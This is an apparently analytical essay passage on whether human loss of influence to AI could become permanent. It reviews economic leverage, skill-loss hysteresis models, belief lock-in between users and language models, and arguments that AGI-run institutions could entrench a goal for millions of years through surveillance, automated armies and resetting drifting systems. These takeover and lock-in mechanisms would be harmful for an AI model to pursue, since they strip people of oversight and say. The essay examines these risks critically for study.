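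Oil states also need people to produce the oil. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. His state was built on income that did not come from taxpayers, but workers could still cut it off by striking. The people who ran data centres and power stations could do the same to a government that lived on AI income. If AI and robots did those jobs too, people would lose this last form of leverage. Reasoning from oil states could therefore lead us to underestimate how badly full automation would damage people's ability to recover influence.

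### Replacing labour with ownership

If people can no longer gain influence by working, they might gain it by owning the companies that replace them. Shareholders receive profits without working, and they can vote to replace directors, sell their shares or spend their dividends on political campaigns. For this to protect most people, ownership would have to be widespread, courts would have to enforce property rights, and shareholders would have to understand their companies' actions well enough to use their votes.

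Autor and Kausik's economic model suggests that workers might be able to buy into this wealth. In the model, the average wage is w = λ(Y/L), where λ is the share of output that goes to workers and Y/L is output per hour of work. Automation lowers λ but can raise Y/L by a larger percentage, in which case wages rise even as workers' share of output falls. Using US data from 1954 to 2019, Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1% fall in labour's share raises average wages by about 2.4%. In the best case, workers could invest some of those higher wages and collect part of the growing return to capital.

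This opportunity would not last indefinitely. If λ fell to zero, wages would be zero too, however much the economy produced. The estimate also comes from an economy that still needed a lot of human labour. Autor and Kausik's model assumes competitive markets, but if labour's share fell because a few firms had gained market power, wages would probably fall with it. Autor and Kausik also warn that democratic governments could become less stable if workers did not own a significant part of the capital.

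In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital would be enough. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with enormous wealth and political power but gradually lost its position to people who were better at creating and running industrial businesses. Human owners could similarly fall behind AI systems that were better at managing capital.

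This is a useful warning because the aristocrats lost their dominance without having their land confiscated. Many remained rich for generations, but industry grew faster than their estates, cheap imported grain reduced the value of farmland in the late nineteenth century, and reforms gave other people a larger share of the vote. In the terms used earlier, the aristocracy suffered relative disempowerment long before most of its members had trouble affording necessities.

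The comparison is weaker if people own the AI companies. The industrialists owned their factories, whereas an AI system that ran a factory might work for human shareholders. An aristocrat who bought enough shares in railways and mines could share in the growth that displaced his class, and some did. The aristocracy's decline therefore shows that owning the old kind of wealth is not enough to keep influence, but it is weaker evidence about whether owners of the new kind would keep control of it.

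Even with broad ownership, people might not keep the means to win influence back, because ownership is a legal claim that has force only if courts, officials and police uphold it. A shareholder who no longer understood the company, in a country whose government no longer needed its citizens, would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the state. Broad ownership could slow the loss of influence and make it more comfortable, but it can't replace people's leverage over the institutions that protect property.

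### Whether people would fight back in time

All of this may make people seem too passive. Jedlička raises this objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment. He thinks organised opposition could change the course of AI long before machines could suppress it.

The reaction might even come before the technology. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social development caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI. For example, if enough voters believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they might elect a government that restricted it, which would make the prediction less likely to come true. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a valued freedom often try to restore it, a response known as reactance.

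He expects conflict over jobs in particular. People whose income depends on AI companies could form one political bloc, and those who had lost work or independence another. Many of the workers at risk from AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers that earlier machines displaced. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, a union of film and television writers, used its leverage while studios still needed its members, going on strike partly to demand protection from AI.

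Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be worldwide. The European Union has traditionally protected workers and regulated markets, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has mostly avoided binding rules. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in these places and to meet different kinds of opposition. If he is right, some countries could keep the means to win influence back after others had lost them, and might be able to help those others. V-Dem found that foreign support contributed to many U-turns, which makes such help more plausible, although the support worked only alongside a strong movement at home.

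Part of the criticism seems slightly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check. But they say much less about what opponents would do in the years before automated police became effective, when opposition would have its best chance.

The best reply on their behalf is that resistance helps only while its means still work. If a government stopped needing people's labour, the same number of angry people who could once have forced it to change course could achieve nothing. Jedlička's own examples show that anger guarantees little. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, but he accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, even though the economy then needed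 huge numbers of workers.

Jedlička says that a suppressed uprising might strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or even fixing a society's path permanently. He doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have done so before, since we are the people who happened to survive.

Differences between countries might not preserve people's means to win influence back either, since competition could force a country that resisted automation to copy its rivals or rely on their restraint. This would depend on how large an advantage automation gave, and on whether countries could agree to limit it.

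The two sides differ over how often protests would succeed as AI displaces more people. Both can expect more protests, so counting them would not settle the disagreement. Researchers could compare strikes at more and less automated firms in the same industry to see whether workers still won concessions where machines could do most of their jobs. They could also combine the V-Dem record with data on government revenue to test whether slides into autocracy are harder to reverse where the state relies less on taxing its people.

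Evidence on policing would be especially useful but harder to interpret. Governments that expect unrest may buy more surveillance technology, so a simple comparison could make the technology look ineffective even if it was preventing protests. A better study would follow similar cities that adopted it at different times and check whether people could still organise, officers still refused orders and protesters still won anything.

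If workers and protesters won about as often as before while automation advanced, that would support Jedlička's view that societies can change direction along the way. If they protested more but won less, that would support the view that people were losing the means to regain influence, and perhaps also the skills to take the work back. Neither result would show what happens when a government has an army with no human soldiers. By the time anyone could observe that, a failed revolt might leave people unable to act on what they had learned.

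## Looking for processes that make the loss feed on itself

People could keep their elections, courts and unions and still be unable to regain their influence if losing it had changed the conditions that supported it. For example, an order from Parliament would not bring back the skills of a tax office that had lost its experts. If losses like this make further losses more likely, removing the original cause may not undo its effects.

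### Why removing the cause may not be enough

A system has hysteresis if it does not return to its old state when the cause of the change goes away. Shallow lakes are a well-known example. In a clear lake, plants on the bottom hold the mud in place, which keeps the water clear enough for light to reach them. If too much fertiliser washes in from farms, algae cloud the water, the plants die, and the loose mud helps keep the water cloudy. Cutting the fertiliser back to its old level may not restore the lake, because the plants that kept it clear are gone.

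The lake therefore has two stable states, clear and cloudy, over a range of fertiliser levels, and its history determines which one it is in. A clear lake recovers from a disturbance unless it is pushed past a threshold between the two states. Beyond that threshold, the water keeps getting cloudier until it settles in the cloudy state.

A trade union could behave in a similar way. A large union wins good contracts, which attract more members, while a union too small to win them loses the members it has. Suppose a new law makes it harder to collect dues, and half the members leave. Repealing the law will bring them back only if the union still has enough members to win good contracts.

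Unlike a system that is merely slow to recover, a system with hysteresis does not get better if people leave it alone. The loss need not be permanent, though, because a strong enough push can carry the system back over the threshold. Lake managers have cleared some cloudy lakes by removing most of the fish that stir up the mud. On the four-step scale used earlier, hysteresis would usually make a loss reversible at great cost, and irreversible only if nobody could supply the push.

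### How the economy, the state and culture could worsen one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these three would keep one another in check, even though governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains both.

The links between the economy, government and culture can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway government policy and public attitudes. But governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes, after researchers and campaigners had changed people's minds. The same links could therefore help people recover influence, and whether they do probably depends on who has more influence to begin with.

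Another reason is that repairing one system can move the problem to another. Basic income payments funded by taxes on AI companies would let people spend again, so companies would again have a reason to make what households want. But the payments would also make citizens more dependent on the state, which has its own reasons to replace people with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern in culture. A government that polices AI-made media to protect its citizens also gains power over how they understand the world. Giving voters more power over the government would reduce that danger but expose the government more to whatever was shaping the voters' opinions. The warning is useful because each remedy is sensible on its own. It does not show that every remedy fails, since a country could, for instance, make the payments a constitutional right that ministers cannot easily withdraw.

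Their remaining reason is that the same incentives act on all three systems. A company, a ministry and a film studio might each hand work to AI because it is cheaper. That would explain why all three systems could weaken at once, leaving none strong enough to help the others. But a shared cause is not feedback. If a tax removed AI's cost advantage, all three might hire people again.

How much influence people lose depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on an invented scale. This weakens their hold on the state, which then lets companies take another 5 points. If each loss is half the size of the one before, the losses add up to 20 points. If each is as large as the last, they continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of single links in such a loop, such as corporate lobbying, but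 do not measure the feedback around a full loop. It is therefore plausible that the losses reinforce each other, but a runaway loss is still an assumption.

### A model of skill and delegation

Several papers from 2026 put feedback of this kind into equations, mostly for skills, which are easier to measure than influence. Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, three electrical engineers, offer the most detailed version in *The enrichment paradox*. It has two main quantities, both running from 0 to 1. H is how capable people are at some kind of work (not their agency, which H stood for earlier), and D is the share of that work they delegate to AI. Capability changes over time as follows:

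dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows people who know nothing to start learning. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at a rate set by β and speeds up as people delegate more.

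A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here K is the AI's capability and D̄ is the average level of delegation in the population. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. The parameter γ sets how strongly they respond to the AI's advantage, and δ sets the strength of the social pressure.

The equations form a loop in which people delegate more to a better AI, delegation weakens their skills, and weaker skills make the AI look better still. For any K below 1, there are two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything.

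Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with 50 runs at each of 50 levels of AI capability (K). Average human skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and about 0.05 when K was 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85, where skill fell most steeply. The threshold stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other assumptions.

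The two equations alone do not produce a cliff there, since full skill remains stable until K reaches 1. In the simulation, random variation pushes some people across the boundary earlier, and social pressure then pushes others across. Everyone also started with a skill of about 0.8. The starting point affects the outcome in a system with two stable states, so the figure of 0.85 probably depends partly on that choice.

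In a two-skill version of Park and colleagues' model, people who delegated one skill to AI could spend the freed time improving the other. This modestly raised their total capability, but only while the AI was good at the first skill alone. Once the AI was good at both, people's ability in both collapsed. This agrees with the reason Kulveit and colleagues give for treating AI differently from the calculator, though in the model the result follows directly from the assumptions.

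### What the studies of lost skill found

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate β using studies of four skills. The last column below shows how long it would take to lose half of each skill if its rate held.

| Skill | Decline used | Exposure | Forgetting rate β | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' exam performance after using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
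| Doctors' detection of growths in the bowel | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 35 weeks |
| Spatial memory of people who use GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

These calibrations do not test the model, because each one uses a single observed decline to set a single number. The model was therefore bound to match, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the declines are also doubtful. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, not the amount of skill pilots lost. The 30% comes from a correlation between GPS use and poorer spatial memory, which does not measure the size of a decline.

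The colonoscopy result comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI. The drop is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of it. The review found no other study that measured such a loss directly.

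A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse than when they started.

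The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow for a moderate decline, and the trial used a different measure of success. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in some of their work, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. The Norwegian doctors may have lost some skill while using AI and then quickly regained it, which would count against hysteresis, or they may never have lost any. Pedersen and colleagues did not report how well the doctors did unaided during the AI phase, so their results cannot show which happened.

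Park and colleagues report a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had never had access. The students may have forgotten what they knew, but they could equally have never learned the new material, because the AI did the exercises for them. Students whose AI gave hints instead of answers showed no such deficit. Park and colleagues present this group as having recovered, but the hints prevented a deficit rather than reversing one.

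### Whether school scores and benchmarks can stand in for societies

The paper's main test uses PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The average mathematics score across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their learning equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation. The equation has three parameters and accounted for about 95% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.946). Separate straight lines for each country fitted slightly better (R² = 0.981) but used 30 parameters, and a standard statistical penalty for extra parameters favoured the equation.

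This is a neat result, but it provides little evidence about the danger in question. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the scores date from before most pupils had used a chatbot. Using the internet is also different from delegating mathematics to a machine. Average scores vary much more between countries than over time, so a model can achieve a high R² by getting each country's general level right. More than half of the average decline came after 2018, a period that includes the COVID-19 school closures. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

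They also count the small size of the decline as evidence for the model, because it suggests that calculator-like tools are safe. The test is not very demanding if both a fall in scores and the modest size of that fall support the model. More importantly, no country in the data gave up the technology, so we can't tell from the scores whether lost skill comes back.

The paper measures AI's capability by dividing its scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. Taken literally, these results mean that whole societies passed the threshold more than three years ago. But passing a medical exam doesn't show that an AI can run a clinic, and people often keep doing a job for years after a machine can do it in theory. Park and colleagues call the scores upper bounds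 and the threshold itself a hypothesis.

### Testing the claim that lost skill would not return

The paper's most striking claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Its own equation allows a check. Suppose people have lost a skill completely, so H = 0, and then stop delegating altogether, so D = 0. The forgetting term disappears, leaving dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). The time they would need to get back to half of full skill is then

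t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/α. The paper instead uses a timescale of 1/(αε), which is 100/α, more than twenty times as long. That figure assumes people keep learning at the speed of a complete beginner, but in the equation, what they learn helps them learn faster. For α = 0.05, the value in the paper's simulations, Park and colleagues say reaching half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time, but their equation gives 92. A separate calculation in the paper gives 77.8 for recovery with this ε, which is much closer to 92.

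The recovery time depends heavily on the length of a "unit". The PISA fit gives α = 0.013 without stating the unit, but it is probably a year, since the scores follow calendar years. Recovery from a total loss would then take about 350 years, long enough to treat the loss as permanent for most purposes. If α were 0.1 a year, recovery would take about 46 years, roughly one working life.

These recoveries also start from zero skill, and a decade of delegation might not bring people anywhere near that. At the forgetting rate from the PISA fit, 0.004 a year, ten years of complete delegation would lower average skill by only about 4%, which would take roughly eight years of full practice to undo. At the rate from the Polish colonoscopy study, a decade would eliminate almost all skill, but doctors learn colonoscopy in a few years rather than a few centuries, so they would presumably relearn it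 much faster.

The model does contain a lasting trap, largely because AI remains available and better than people. As long as K is well above H, people keep delegating, and once they delegate everything they stop learning. Taking the AI away would start a recovery, so the paper goes further than its equations when it concludes that a society that lost its AI could not recover a fully delegated skill through policy alone. Such a society might still suffer terribly while it relearned the skill, if it needed that skill to keep the power on or grow food.

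On the earlier scale, this trap looks more like a loss where the only people who could reverse it are unwilling to. Somebody could limit delegation and let people practise, but everyone has a reason to keep using the better tool.

Park and colleagues compare the process to the evolution of *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost most of its genes because its host does the work for it. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike bacteria, can relearn what they have lost if they keep textbooks, recordings and a few practising experts. In the model, these would raise ε, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 would halve the recovery time.

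### Models in which stopping is not enough

A stronger trap appears in a model by Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*. Battu is interested in people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which he calls adaptive capacity and writes as z. People maintain it by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. If AI supplies the answers, they explore less. With s as the amount of exploration, capacity changes as

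dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first part describes rebuilding, at a rate set by η, and the second describes decay, at a rate set by ρ. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which makes rebuilding disproportionately hard when capacity is low. Battu's reason is that people learn from mentors, established routines and institutional memory, and a group that has lost most of its capacity has lost those too.

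He uses illustrative numbers to show how hysteresis could arise. If AI use is at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, capacity settles at 0.71 if it starts above a threshold of 0.29, and at 0 if it starts below. If AI use rises above about 0.58, the higher state disappears and capacity begins to fall. If people then cut their AI use back to 0.5, capacity recovers if it is still above 0.29. If it has dropped below that, it keeps falling, even though the same level of AI use could previously sustain a capacity of 0.71. To recover, people would have to rebuild capacity directly, for example through apprenticeships and retraining.

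Recovery also depends on how far they cut back on AI. With the same numbers, giving it up entirely would lower the threshold to about 0.05, so any society with more than a twentieth of its full capacity would recover by itself. A partial cutback could therefore fail where giving up AI entirely would work, although giving it up entirely would be much harder to agree on.

The loss might also be hard to see as it happens. People with little adaptive capacity can still do familiar work well, and the weakness shows only when changed conditions require them to abandon an old routine. In Battu's model, the chance that they abandon it falls much faster than capacity itself. For a moderately difficult change, lowering capacity (z) from 0.8 to 0.2 makes them more than forty times less likely to do so. By the time a crisis revealed the problem, capacity might already be below the threshold.

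This result depends on γ. If γ were below 1, capacity would recover smoothly once people started exploring again. The effect also reverses if an AI system encourages people to explore, for example by asking for their own diagnosis before giving its answer. Battu has not fitted the model to data, but he suggests a good test, in which researchers would bring different teams to the same level of AI use by different routes and then give them unfamiliar problems. If only current use mattered, the teams would do equally well. If the teams with a history of heavy use did worse, and retraining closed the gap, that would be evidence of hysteresis.

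*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to governments. Officials concentrate on visible crises, so the experts who work on slower problems leave. The government then relies more on AI, and fewer people are left who could challenge the AI's advice. Sahoo proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes could no longer restore human capacity. Rebuilding might still be possible, but it would cost so much compared with using AI that no institution would choose it.

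This is a helpful way to describe how a loss could last without anything physically preventing its reversal. The paper's simulations put the threshold 15 to 20 years away in the main case, and 8 to 50 years away under other assumptions. These dates are not very informative, because Sahoo assumes the rates of decline, drawing on studies of topics such as outsourcing and forgetting. In the main case, full delegation removes 8% of capacity a year and disuse another 9%. The simulations also cannot show that recovery would fail, because the equation multiplies each year's capacity by a number that never exceeds 1, so capacity can never rise.

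Sahoo also cites the US federal budget, reporting that spending on prevention and long-term planning fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. The figures need checking, because Sahoo equates $150 billion in 2007 with about 86% of federal spending, which was well over $2 trillion that year. Even if the trend is right, political priorities could explain it, and it isn't evidence about AI.

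### Feedback between people's beliefs and language models

Influence over culture could erode through a different loop, in which people and AI systems learn their opinions from each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues model a group of people estimating the same unknown quantity. The people report their beliefs to a language model, which combines them and sends back the result. Each person treats this answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they said earlier. They therefore count their own opinion twice, become more confident and pass that confidence back to the model.

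The group settles on a false belief if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person and λ₂ is how much weight they give the AI. With 100 people, a weight of slightly more than 0.1 on each side would be enough. As with the rounds of damage described earlier, an error grows only if each trip around the loop returns more than went in. But people usually give each voice less weight as a group gets larger, so a chatbot with millions of users is not necessarily past the threshold. The loop would also weaken if people realised that the AI was partly repeating them.

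Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. These copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that was given only the group's beliefs. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group's opinions gathered near one end of the scale. This shows that language models can move one another toward an extreme position. Real people also have friends, newspapers and their own experiences, and may change their opinions less easily.

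The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users, collected over a year on a site that offered free access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

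These findings justify further study, but Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. What people type also doesn't always reflect what they believe. Someone who learns that a chatbot is good at drafting letters might stop asking it about religion without any change in their faith. The study also did not follow people who stopped using the chatbot, so it cannot show whether their ideas would have become varied again.

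### From lost skill to lost influence

Skill loss could make disempowerment permanent only through a chain of effects, starting with people who rely on AI becoming worse at working without it. There is some evidence that this happens, though the Norwegian trial suggests that it does not always happen and that good design may prevent it.

The loss would then have to spread from individuals to whole occupations. In one version of the simulation, Park and colleagues replace 2% of the population at each step with newcomers who are only as skilled as the current average, so each weakened generation trains a weaker one. When they instead give newcomers a fixed skill of 0.5, as a good school system might, skill still collapses, but more slowly. Decline across generations is a reasonable worry in professions where people learn on the job, but it remains an assumption because none of the deskilling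 studies followed more than one generation.

The step from lost skill to lost influence is the weakest. Most people cannot fly an aeroplane or perform a colonoscopy, yet passengers and patients influence airlines and hospitals by going elsewhere, suing or voting for stricter rules. Skill matters for influence mainly when people need it to check what an institution is doing, or to threaten to stop doing its work. For example, if accountants forgot how to audit a company without AI, the public could lose a way of holding companies to account.

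The loop would be complete only if lost influence caused further losses of skill. For example, a public with little say over hospitals or ministries might be unable to insist that they keep training people. This is plausible, but none of these models measures it, and they mostly leave out political resistance, which could interrupt the process at any point.

People could also lose influence without losing any skill. A translator may be as good as ever and still have no bargaining power if nobody needs to hire one. Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is about people no longer being needed, so a finding that AI does not erode skills would remove one obstacle to recovery but would not refute that argument. Retraining translators who had lost their skills would not give anyone a reason to hire them while AI remained cheaper.

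## Estimating how long the loss would last

A loss of influence to AI could last much longer than past losses of power. Most governments that took power away from their people have fallen or softened within a few generations, but they had human rulers, who grew old, and human supporters, who could desert them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would remove these limits and make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

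They mainly claim that this would be possible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but they don't assume superintelligence. They also allow that the most stable institutions might become feasible only some time after AGI arrives.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

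An institution can't pursue a goal for that long if it loses track of what the goal was. Writing preserves only part of what the writer meant. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a dilemma created by modern technology. An AI system could learn a goal in far more detail, and the institution could store that system and consult it centuries later.

Digital storage also makes random damage easy to correct. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of containing an error, and a computer accepts whatever most of the copies contain. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five copies about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies in many parts of the world, too far apart for one earthquake or fire to damage them all.

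The institution would then need workers who carried out the goal faithfully. Human officials always have some aims of their own. AI systems might not, but only if their designers could reliably give them the intended goal. This is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues think a stable institution would need to solve only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and the institution could use slow, expensive checks on them because it could ban any faster rivals.

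Even a well-aligned system might change its goals as it learned about the world. Error correction can't prevent this, because it only protects data from damage, and these changes would result from the system working as designed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original system, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. If some line of argument kept changing its systems' goals, it could forbid anyone to pursue it. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy or technology.

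Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of the case than of the rest. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They would expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge if designers never solved the alignment problem, so that failure would not necessarily give people their influence back.

Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years. This would starve people but might not affect machines that ran on nuclear power.

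When considering threats from enemies, they assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. They estimated that renting hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and expected the price to fall. Less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space. They see cybersecurity as the main weakness, because one successful attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

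They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up economic growth and new technology. Over billions or trillions of years, it might meet aliens. Setting that possibility aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

This is a strong argument that a power that already dominates the world could be extremely stable, but it is much less informative about a world without such a power.

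### What ended earlier regimes

Finnveden and colleagues also examine why states have been unstable in the past, and what might remove each cause.

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign neighbours to invade it or make it look bad.

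Rulers also age and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, something else usually removes dictators first, and longer lives would do little to stabilise a regime unless it also dealt with the other causes of losing power. AI rulers would not age, and backup copies would protect them from assassination.

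New technology can change which values help a society succeed. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would stop at "technological maturity", the point at which people or AI systems have invented every major technology. They might stop mattering earlier if one group became so dominant that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

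Rebellion is the remaining cause, and an automated army would make it much harder, as the earlier discussion of coups and mutinies explained.

All of this concerns how long a particular regime would last, but the loss of human influence could last much longer. If one AI-run state conquered another, or a company's AI systems adopted new goals, the regime would have changed but people might still have no say. The relevant rate is how often people would regain influence, which could be far lower than the rate at which regimes change. It could also be higher, because a regime can return some influence without falling, as several monarchies did when they accepted elected parliaments.

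### MacAskill's additional mechanisms

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He thinks several developments could make civilisation settle into one state too.

The ability to design future minds could make the loss last longer. Most future minds would probably be AI systems with preferences that someone had chosen, and parents or governments might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children. A dictator whose citizens had been designed to approve of him would not need to watch them. Values could also stop changing without a dictator. If moral progress partly depends on each generation questioning the last, a society that designed its children to agree with it could stop progressing even if everyone meant well.

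People might also be able to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. Social pressure could spread the practice beyond zealots, for example if people were trusted only once they had made themselves unable to sympathise with some hated ideology.

Other mechanisms reduce disruption. Technological maturity would end upheavals from new inventions, and better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. Countries could make treaties enforced by AI systems, with each side checking that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country might make an irrevocable commitment on its own, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would cause it great harm.

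The division of power among several groups could also become permanent if territory became much easier to defend than to attack, which is known as defence-dominance. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might give defenders a lasting advantage, unlike the temporary one they had from castles and trenches. Whoever held the most power when space settlement began could then keep a large share of the universe's resources indefinitely. He thinks this might happen surprisingly soon after AGI, since sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

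MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance here means how widely the possible futures differ in value, so a fall of a third would mean that events this century had settled a substantial part of how well the future goes but left most of it open. The estimate is a judgement that he supports with arguments about each mechanism and forecasts of when AGI will arrive, rather than a calculation from data.

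The estimate is also not the probability that people will permanently lose their influence, because it covers good outcomes that become permanent as well as bad ones. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to things other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, so those two risks together would account for less than a sixth of the total variance.

### Whether a loss could last with nobody trying to make it last

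Most of these mechanisms need somebody who wants to hold on to power. A dictator has to order the loyal army, and a government has to write the constitution that its AI systems will enforce. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has nobody in that role. This is the main difficulty in using the work on lock-in to argue that people would lose their influence permanently.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might settle with little deliberate effort, given technological maturity, human immortality, the ability to align AI with any goal using few resources, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining power whatever they ultimately want. The last condition would stop some values from outcompeting others. But it fits gradual disempowerment badly, because that process depends on institutions with less human involvement outcompeting those with more.

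One answer is that the drift would eventually produce someone who did want to hold on to power. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one in the end. If the chance is 0.1% a year, it rises to 63% over a thousand years and 99% over five thousand. Karnofsky gives a related reason in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). A society that opposes lock-in has to keep resisting it, whereas a few years under leaders who favour it could be enough to make it last indefinitely.

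AI could speed up wars and technological change so much that any group in power might invest in stability just to survive. A population that had already lost its leverage would find it harder to stop such a group.

This answer is plausible, but it shows only that some arrangement would eventually become stable, and that could be one in which people have influence. Suppose that each year people had a 1% chance of regaining their influence, while some group or AI system had a 0.1% chance of entrenching itself against them. People would regain it first about 10 times out of 11. They would then have to protect it, or they could lose it again. The chance of entrenchment might also fall as people learned to guard against it. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the total chance of entrenchment would never rise above about 18%.

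Even without an ambitious ruler, competition could keep people from regaining control. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions that resist the pressure to remove people lose out to those that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could continue after the handover. Once AI systems set the pace of business, other firms need still more AI to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking the infrastructure's collapse.

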